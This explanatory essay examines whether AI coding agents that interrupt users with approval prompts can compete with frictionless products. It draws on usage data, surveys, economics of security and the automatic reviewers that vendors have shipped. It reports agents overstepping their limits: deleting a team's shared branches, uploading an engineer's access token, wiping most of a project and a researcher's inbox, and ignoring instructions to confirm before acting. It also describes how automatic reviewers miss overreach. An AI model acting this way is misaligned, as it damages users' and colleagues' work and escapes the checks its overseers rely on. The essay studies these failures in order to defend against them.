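# Whether AI agents that demand their users' attention can survive competition from frictionless products

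## What is complacency-resistant agent design, and why might a market punish it?

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by acting on files, accounts, programs or websites. It can run a command that a chatbot could only suggest. Because a wrong command can do real damage, many agents ask their user before they act. For example, a developer has been working with a coding agent since the morning. The agent has asked forty-nine times whether it may run the tests, edit a file or install a package, and the developer has pressed "yes" each time because it was the right answer. The fiftieth request looks the same, with a line of code and a choice between allow and deny, but it would delete a set of branches (parallel versions of the project) from the server that the whole team shares. The developer had told the agent to clean up old branches, but meant the ones on their own laptop.

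The scene is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes nearly the same deletion. The real deletion comes from an internal log of agent misbehaviour, which also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster and one that tried to alter the structure of a live database.

Complacency-resistant design aims to keep users exercising judgment on an agent's consequential actions, even after long trouble-free use, by making those requests stand out from routine ones. It does this with friction, meaning the time, effort or attention a product demands of its user before an action goes ahead. Users mostly dislike friction, and companies that sell agents compete for users. Whether such design can last therefore depends on how much of a burden the friction is, what harm it prevents,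 and who would bear each.

### Prompts, complacency and fatigue

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action the agent proposes. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 used this kind of runtime approval. They note that a single instruction to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer faces dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

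Many of these prompts also give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes part of the problem in 105 of 290 reports to the user's review. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Complacency is a decline in how often a person checks a system that usually works. Psychologists studied it in operators of automated machinery long before coding agents existed. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions agree that a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performance fails as a result. Complacency is also more likely when the system is highly reliable, so better agents may not solve the problem, since they give users fewer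 reasons to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental literature and found complacency in both experts and novices. It arose when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A developer who writes code in one window while an agent works in another is in much the same position.

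*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people completing programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. This small laboratory study shows that people can miss defects in plausible output, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that they check less carefully after months of use.

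Approval fatigue is the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. A complacent user stops checking because the agent keeps getting things right, while a fatigued user has run out of patience with the questions and may not trust the agent at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. So a vendor can't tell from a high approval rate alone (97% of prompts, in Anthropic's count for Claude Code) whether users trust the agent.

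Adding more prompts can make fatigue worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about two guards on the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The first reviewer reads all five requests with care. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second is approving by reflex and lets a malicious action through. The paper's results come from modelling rather than from observing people, but the mechanism fits older security research. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises that research, which found that few users read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people more or less automatically accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate.

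Risk compensation is a different hazard, in which people take more risks because they feel protected, offsetting part of the protection. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts the textbook case, Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers drove more aggressively after seatbelt laws came in. The size of the effect is still disputed, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) calls it "long-debated". The latter paper extends the idea to groups of agents, arguing that software that can easily undo their mistakes encourages sloppier action. Human users could respond the same way. If they believe a safeguard will catch disasters, they may hand the agent broader tasks and passwords that give it more access, and an approval prompt can itself create that belief.

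### Forms the design can take

Complacency-resistant design covers a family of devices. Some are common in ordinary software and some exist for agents mainly as proposals.

- Stops reserved for irreversible or costly actions, also called selective friction. The agent reads files and runs tests without asking, and halts before it deletes a database. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-step version: rules first block what is never acceptable, other rules then wave through what is low-risk, and only the remainder reaches a person.
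- Typed confirmation. The user has to type the name of the thing the agent is about to delete, which a reflexive keypress can't do.
- A stated reason before approval. The user writes a line on why the action should go ahead, and so has to form a view of what the action is.
- Waiting periods. The action goes ahead only after a delay of a minute or a day, during which the user can still cancel.
- Planted test prompts. Now and then the product shows a fake dangerous request and records whether the user catches it. Anthropic used this device in an experiment with paid testers, where a research vendor swapped the text of one prompt per session for a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. A product could do the same thing permanently.
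- Autonomy that shrinks when review is careless. A user who approves everything in half a second loses some of the agent's freedom until their review improves.

Cars offer a precedent for the last of these. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* discusses driver-assistance systems that switch themselves off or lock the driver out when they detect inattention, and notes that drivers defeat the steering-wheel sensor by placing an object on the wheel. Agents, by contrast, tend to gain permissions. Wang and colleagues describe how each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and they found only two systems with a way to narrow it again.

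Some of the remedies are outside the product. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists retrospective audits, monitoring that flags low-quality approvals, and changes to the reviewer's job, such as dropping output targets that penalize people for taking time to read. Requiring a typed confirmation won't achieve much in a team that judges its members by how much code they ship.

Frequent prompts alone don't make an agent's design complacency-resistant. If the agent asks for approval in the same way whether it is reading a file or wiping a disk, the prompts add friction but wear out the attention they need. The term also excludes safeguards that ask nothing of the user, such as a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, or an automatic reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Both can prevent harm even while the user is asleep.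 In bypass mode, the agent acts without approval from either the user or an automatic reviewer. According to Anthropic's engineers, bypass mode needs no upkeep but offers no protection, while the sandbox is safe but needs new configuration for each added capability, and its isolation breaks when a task needs the network.

In practice, a product can combine these categories by running the agent in a sandbox, letting an automatic reviewer settle routine cases and requiring a typed confirmation for the few actions that nobody can undo. Selecting those actions is difficult, and users will treat a badly chosen stop as just another interruption. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* has the software sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, but acknowledges that a coarse sorting stops safe actions and a very fine one is hard to maintain. *Let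 the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the confirmation prompt how easily an action can be undone, since deleting a file that the user can restore in seconds is a different decision from permanently changing a system.

### Why a market might penalise it

Suppose for now that a well-chosen stop prevents some accidents, though how many is a contested empirical question. There are still reasons to expect buyers to prefer products without it.

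Friction reliably interrupts users every day, and the burden grows as agents get more useful. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that human review of every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions stretch to hours or run in parallel. She is writing for Anthropic, which was promoting an alternative to prompts at the time, but the point is hard to dispute. The harm that friction prevents is rare and delayed. Most days pass without harm even when an agent has no friction, so users have trouble telling when friction has worked. A user who compares two agents over a two-week trial will learn how annoying each one is but almost nothing about which is more likely to wreck a database.

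*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of what happens to quality that buyers can't see, with used cars as its example. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives a version with round numbers. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who expects an even chance of either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

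Akerlof's own model shows that the outcome can be even worse, with no cars sold at all. Suppose quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. At a price p of up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. Raising the price above 2 brings out no more cars, and the average one is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer, again less than the price.

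Anderson used the model to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. It fits agents imperfectly, and the difference arguably puts agents that add friction at a greater disadvantage. A good used car and a bad one look alike to buyers, but an agent that interrupts its user before dangerous actions looks worse than one that doesn't, because users notice the interruptions from the first day and don't see the accidents they prevent.

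The lemons model assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods, but Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes that sellers of security know any more than their customers. It proposes a "market for silver bullets", in which neither side can tell what works. Agent vendors can probably judge their products better than the security firms of 2010 could, since they have logs of what their agents did and what users approved. But a vendor who can't measure the benefit of a stop has even less reason to defend it against customers' complaints.

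Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names (which let a disappointed customer punish the seller by going elsewhere) and licensing. Independent testing might also help, but Anderson criticized how it had worked in security, where vendors paid for their own evaluations and could look for the most lenient evaluator.

The remaining reason is that part of the loss falls on other people. In the opening scene, the branches belonged to the whole team. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user told the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, though it could have been a colleague's. Anderson, crediting the economist Hal Varian, notes that computer owners might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines but would hardly spend $1 to stop those machines being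 used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare network insecurity to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines don't bear the full consequences.

Who bears the loss from a security failure can matter more than how much anyone spends to prevent it. Anderson's best example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was close to impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Other differences between the countries might explain this, but it fits Anderson's general rule that trouble is likely when the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

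Competition between vendors adds to the pressure. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies have the usual incentives to make safe products (sales, reputation, lawsuits and regulation), but that these are weaker than in other industries. Customers can't evaluate a complex model, regulators struggle to, and harm often falls on third parties. Companies are also racing each other. If one cuts safety spending to move faster, it gains an advantage over the others, which gives them a reason to cut too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if none of them cut safety spending, but each expects to gain by cutting its own.

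Their paper is mostly about how much care a company takes while developing a system, and the race depends on an assumption they acknowledge, that being early brings at least a moderate advantage. Friction in a finished product is slightly different and fits what they call a performance cost, such as a speed limit on self-driving cars. A vendor that keeps its stops while its rivals drop theirs is selling a slower product. Anderson saw the same force in operating systems, where mandatory security "would subtract value" because it made life harder for the developers the platform needed to attract. With coding agents, developers are the customers. The people who build agents feel this pressure too. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes one of them: "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

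A race of this kind can benefit customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is a collective action problem for the companies in it but good for their customers. If most approval prompts prevent nothing, vendors who compete to remove them are helping their users. The market fails only when it removes friction whose benefits outweighed the time and attention it took.

### An invented example

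As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an hour of a developer's time costs $60 and a year has 220 working days. Without careful review, the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $20,000 loss, which careful review would prevent. The expected loss is therefore $1,000 a year. The user bears 30% of it, or $300, and colleagues, customers or the employer bear the rest.

| | A hundred prompts a day | Three stops a day |
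|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 6 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Time per day | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cost per year | $2,200 | $440 |
| Net result for everyone together | $1,200 worse off | $560 better off |
| Net result for the user alone | $1,900 worse off | $140 worse off |

The stream of prompts costs more than twice the loss it is meant to prevent, even if the user reads the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first. The security researcher Cormac Herley uses similar calculations to argue that users who ignore security advice are often being rational.

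Three well-chosen stops are worth having, because they cost $440 and prevent a loss of $1,000. But the user bears the whole cost and gets only $300 of the benefit. Even a user who understands these figures and is not lazy or complacent will therefore switch the stops off or buy an agent without them. Experience is unlikely to change their mind, because with a 5% yearly chance of the accident, about six users in ten would go a decade without one while sitting through 6,600 stops.

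The result is sensitive to the inputs, which were chosen for illustration. Two stops a day would cost about $293, which the user would just about accept if they gave the same protection. A buyer who bore at least 44% of the loss would accept the original $440, and this may describe an employer better than an employee. If the stops caught fewer than 44% of the accidents, they would cost more than they saved, even counting everyone's losses. And if a sandbox or an automatic reviewer had already cut the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%, the loss left to prevent would be $200, too little to justify paying $440.

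With the original figures, the user would lose $140 a year by choosing the complacency-resistant agent, even though it would leave everyone together $560 better off. A default setting, company rule, liability regime or regulation would have to offset that loss or take the choice away from the user.

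## Do users abandon agents that ask too often, or switch the questions off?

Users who think an agent's questions aren't worth the interruption can switch them off or buy another agent. With less effort, they can leave the prompts on and press "yes" without reading them. Users who approve blindly or turn the prompts off still pay for the product, and may even like it better, so friction would be a commercial risk mainly if it drove users to a competitor.

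Usage records show directly that many people switch prompts off. Approval rates and surveys are reasonable evidence that many approve prompts without reading them, though much of this evidence is self-reported. There is almost no evidence on whether prompts drive users to other products.

### Approving without reading

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts; its engineering post in March had given 93%. The company infers from the newer figure that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't support that. The inference also suits Anthropic's product, because the company was announcing a new default that replaces most prompts with an automatic reviewer.

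Suppose users should refuse one request in a hundred. A user who reads every prompt and judges perfectly would approve 99% of them, only one percentage point less than a user who approves everything without reading. Real users approve 97%, so they refuse more often than the perfect reviewer would.

Nobody knows what share of requests are dangerous, but it is probably small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Those actions weren't Claude Code prompts, and a reversible action can still do damage. But if dangerous requests are anywhere near that rare, most refusals must have other causes, such as the agent taking the wrong approach.

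An overall approval rate doesn't show what share of dangerous requests users refuse, which would be the useful number. A user who refuses 3% of prompts might be catching every dangerous command or none of them. Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the planted commands, is more direct evidence.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, against 3% of permission prompts. This shows that users are willing to push back. But some of the gap would remain even if users read every plan and prompt, because a plan can be wrong in many ways and rejecting one is a normal step towards a better plan, whereas a request to run the tests is usually fine.

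The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret too. Users may be reading less, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad actions. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it counted the same way both times.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, recruiting them through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid research panel in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after discarding those that were incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. About half of the respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

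So a developer can review code carefully but approve commands casually. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because developers can reread code changes at leisure in a diff, a line-by-line record, whereas to answer an approval prompt they have to predict an action's effect in the middle of other work. Developers who habitually inspected diffs were less likely to approve some of the riskier actions without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

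The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). Approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can also be sensible, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

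They also found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven action types. A survey taken at one point in time can't explain why, but these results give little support to the idea that warning people about agents will make them read the prompts.

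*Let the Agent Do It?* gives a more mixed picture. Its researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because people were judging themselves. The participants were volunteers from professional networks and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

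But about 77% of respondents in that survey said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. And 22% refuse to give blanket permission because they prefer to be asked each time, so an agent that asks has customers, even if they are a minority. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people who could have set standing rules for an agent mostly chose to have it ask them instead.

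### Switching the prompts off

Changing a setting is a deliberate act that a vendor can count, whereas approval records don't show whether the user considered the request. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain shell commands without asking. Shell commands are text instructions to the operating system that can do nearly anything to a computer that its owner can.

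Such a rule can be narrow, for instance allowing one program that tidies up code, but many are extremely broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow the agent to run a language such as Python with any input, which is almost as permissive because a Python script can also delete files. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they cover all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they cover only users with a rule, about half did. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

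Some of these people may have switched off more questions than they meant to. A developer tired of approving each test run might allow all Python commands while thinking only of the tests. Anthropic's March post says many users set up blanket rules for convenience.

The August figures also show that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which lets the agent do everything unchecked, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second choice can be much narrower. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which "don't ask again" covers only one text-editing command. So the 62% is best read as the share of users who have ever found a prompt annoying enough to suppress.

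The strongest figure is that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off approval prompts. Users chose this despite the prompts being on by default at the time and the command-line switch being called "dangerously skip permissions". The figure counts sessions rather than people, so heavy users have more weight. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions ran inside a sandbox, where bypass mode is much more reasonable.

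Users also had fewer alternatives than they do now. Anthropic released its automatic reviewer as a trial on 24 March and to all users on 10 July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In June, many people who were fed up with prompts would have had to choose between setting up a sandbox and having no protection.

Interviews help explain why people switch the questions off. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. In Vorwerck's customer stories for Anthropic, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro hated minding approval prompts, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow.

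One of those engineers, Kai Zhou, then built a prototype that sent each proposed action to a small AI model, which approved the routine ones, about 90%, and sent anything sensitive to a human reviewer on Slack. He wanted to remove most of the prompts but keep a few, which is close to selective friction. He later adopted Anthropic's automatic reviewer, but when Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed code change on his behalf, he still checks each review before it goes out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto likewise goes back to checking the agent's actions by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. These examples show that a person can dislike prompts in general and still insist on some of them, but not how common this is, because Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product.

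Agents have damaged users' files after the users switched prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026, and counted automatic approval as a contributing cause in 80. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

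Those 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but comparing the two figures can't show that bypass mode adds hardly any danger. The reports cover 13 products over two years, 83 of the 290 describe a flaw that hadn't been shown to cause harm, and people choose what to report publicly. The collection shows how accidents happen when nobody is asked, but it can't be used to work out how often they happen.

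### More autonomy and more interruptions

A user who stops approving actions one by one hasn't necessarily stopped supervising. In its February 2026 autonomy study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

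Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent, while experienced users let it work and intervene when something looks wrong. On this view, requiring users to approve every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, because safety depends on whether a person can step in when it matters.

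A competent manager might treat a trusted employee that way, but part of the rise in interruptions could be mechanical. A user who gets prompts can object by refusing one. Without prompts, the user has to interrupt instead, so the count can go up even if the user objects as often as before. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt only 9% of turns.

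The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Anthropic's model grouped a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other leading reasons were that the user had got enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the most common reasons. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of their respondents had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

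So the interruptions are good evidence that users care whether the work turns out right, but weaker evidence that they are guarding against disasters. Interrupting is also a poor defence against some disasters. A user who stops an agent after it has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong module loses only that time, but a command that wipes a directory may finish before the user has read it.

Other results also suggest that monitoring doesn't fully replace approval. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by reviewing actions more closely or adding safeguards. These developers tended to scrutinize prompts less, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents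 could choose both answers, and many people probably do both on different days.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions could reflect good supervision of an agent that needed less help, or it could reflect complacency, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

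Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on usage data from Claude Code, is weak evidence that people supervise agents less on long tasks. It finds low supervision, defined as a person being active for at most 30% of a turn, in 83% of the very longest turns and 9% of ordinary ones. But it defines a turn as a stretch of the agent's work between two human inputs, so a very long turn is one in which nobody typed anything for a very long time, and the low supervision is largely built into the definition. The measure doesn't count someone silently watching the screen, and the data don't distinguish an interruption from a helpful addition.

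Experienced users seem to have moved their attention from individual actions to the direction of the work. For most coding this is probably an improvement, since a wrong direction is the more common problem and software is easy to test afterwards. But it leaves users exposed to the rare action that is quick and irreversible. Anthropic also cautions that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it.

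### Leaving for another product

Neither Anthropic's usage data nor these developer surveys measure whether approval prompts make people abandon an agent. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users and say their results don't describe developers who have stopped using agents. A vendor could measure this by randomly giving new users more or fewer prompts and checking how many are still active six months later. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted its automatic reviewer complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but it doesn't report how many customers stay.

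The autonomy study's figures could even reflect users leaving. They compare newer accounts with accounts that have reached hundreds of sessions, so anyone who quit after 20 sessions is missing from the later numbers. If people who kept the prompts on got fed up and left, while people who switched them off stayed, the share of automatic approval would rise with experience even if no individual changed their habits. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust and to users adjusting the default settings. That probably explains most of it, but the published figures don't rule out departures as a cause.

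The little indirect evidence there is suggests that prompts are not the main reason users are unhappy with a product. Wu and colleagues asked developers whether agents were worth their cost, and compared the answers with how often they faced twelve problems that agents cause and ten demands of supervising them. For eleven of the twelve problems, such as plausible but wrong output, developers who often ran into the problem were less likely to find agents worth the money. The same was true for only one of the ten supervision demands, a list that included handling approval requests. When the researchers asked for one thing to fix or add, 58 of the 97 usable answers were about reliability.

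About 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. An agent that stopped only at those points would do what many customers say they want, though they may like the interruptions less in practice.

Most of Wu and colleagues' respondents could easily leave an agent, since 91% used at least two and 74% at least three. A developer with two subscriptions can send the long jobs to the agent that asks less, without cancelling either one. That shift wouldn't show up in a vendor's count of cancellations or in a survey of which agents people use. Other developers may not be free to leave. One respondent said the AI was adding more work than it removed, but "we are very pressured to use it".

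The simplest reason to expect few users to leave is that they can usually change a setting instead. Turning off Claude Code's prompts takes a few seconds, while switching to another agent means setting it up and learning to use it. Because users can remove most of the friction in these studies, the results are limited evidence about complacency-resistant design. If an agent required a typed confirmation before every deletion and users couldn't turn that off, annoyed customers who would otherwise have changed the setting might leave.

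OpenClaw, an open-source agent with permissive settings, spread rapidly in early 2026, but its popularity doesn't show that users chose it for having less friction. Jellyfish Research mentions it alongside the version of Claude Code that runs without a user interface, where there is nobody to answer a prompt. When an agent works while its owner is asleep or out, its lack of friction is hard to separate from its capability, because an agent that has to wait for approval can't do the job.

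In the best-known accident with OpenClaw, the agent began deleting a safety researcher's inbox even though the researcher had told it to confirm before acting. The researcher had chosen a permissive agent and then tried to add a stop to it, which suggests that at least one user wanted more friction than the agent provided. That is evidence against the idea that people chose OpenClaw because they wanted no stops at all. An instruction like this is much weaker than an approval prompt, because it works only if the model follows it, whereas the software around a model can hold an action back until the user answers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 38 reports in which an agent ignored an explicit instruction, and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the model's working context when a long session was condensed.

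To measure how much of OpenClaw's appeal came from its lack of friction, someone would have to offer the same agent with and without prompts and see which version people kept. Claude Code's settings come closer to that test than OpenClaw's popularity does, because turning the prompts off doesn't change what the agent can do. People who were still using Claude Code chose to start a quarter of its sessions with the prompts off.

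## What have vendors shipped in place of approval prompts?

Vendors first let users turn approval prompts off. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added an automatic reviewer that answers most of these prompts. Anthropic has since made the reviewer the default in Claude Code, so a new user who wants to approve each action now has to change a setting.

### From asking every time to never asking

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file edit and shell command. When Anthropic launched its automatic reviewer, it conceded that these prompts kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Until then, users' main alternative was the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` mode. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the first session in this mode opens with a dialog in which the user accepts responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked. Users who accept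 don't normally see it again. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the computer it runs on.

OpenAI's Codex started with fewer prompts because it runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. The `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` setting removes both the prompts and the sandbox, and its short form, `--yolo`, omits the word "dangerously". Users can also turn off only the prompts and keep the sandbox, which is far safer.

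Google's Gemini CLI has a `--yolo` flag too. GitHub Copilot CLI's equivalent is `--allow-all-tools`, and Cursor renamed its "YOLO mode" to "auto-run".

Users started a quarter of Claude Code sessions in bypass mode despite the alarming names. Without figures for the same setting under a less alarming name, it's hard to say how many other people were put off.

Vendors occasionally remove a shortcut that skips approval prompts. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer blog post, gives the history of `--full-auto`, a Codex flag that ran the agent inside its sandbox with no prompts. OpenAI never listed the flag in the help text, but many people used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to make the agent just run. OpenAI finished removing it in August 2026. A longer command does the same job, but users now have to name the sandbox they want.

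OpenAI's case for an automatic reviewer began with the harm that approval prompts do. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that allow almost anything, or approve commands they don't understand. They found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one settings file always allowed a command that launches Codex in `--yolo` mode. This is a good argument against constant prompts but a weaker one against rare prompts, because few people would write such a rule to avoid three prompts a day.

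### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise bypass the prompts. In the version it described in March 2026, each action the agent proposes takes one of three routes:

- Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do actions covered by a narrow rule the user has written.
- Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because developers can inspect them afterwards with version control.
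- Everything else goes to the automatic reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Auto mode sets aside the broadest user rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the reviewer. Users with such a rule were no longer being asked to approve the commands it covered, so auto mode restores a check on them.

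The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than recognising a dangerous one. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the decision. Each action gets a quick yes-or-no check, and only flagged actions get a slower check with step-by-step reasoning. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" isn't permission to delete a batch of them.

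When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the refusal. The user usually doesn't have to respond. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user was available, the March version ended the run. Anthropic says that in the current version, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working.

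Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and it let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample comes from actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

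In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A quick question to the user could prevent this kind of mistake, provided the user read it.

The quick first check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, about twenty times as many as the full system does. Anthropic accepted missing more overreaching actions in order to block fewer harmless ones. Vendors face the same choice between friction and protection with approval prompts.

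Anthropic said that auto mode is a large improvement on bypassing prompts but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. In April 2026, the AI commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that auto mode was much safer than skipping permissions, though not entirely safe.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, keeps the Codex sandbox but changes who reviews the agent's requests to leave it. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer receives more information than its counterpart in Claude Code does, including the results of the agent's earlier actions and the agent's updates to the user. This gives it more context for its decisions but also exposes it to more text that could mislead it.

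Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in the old mode, but the automatic reviewer approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. They report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in the old mode.

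Most of the actions in this example never needed approval from anyone, because the sandbox already limited what they could do. Claude Code's developers could therefore also reduce prompts by making a sandbox easier to set up, and rely less on a model's judgment.

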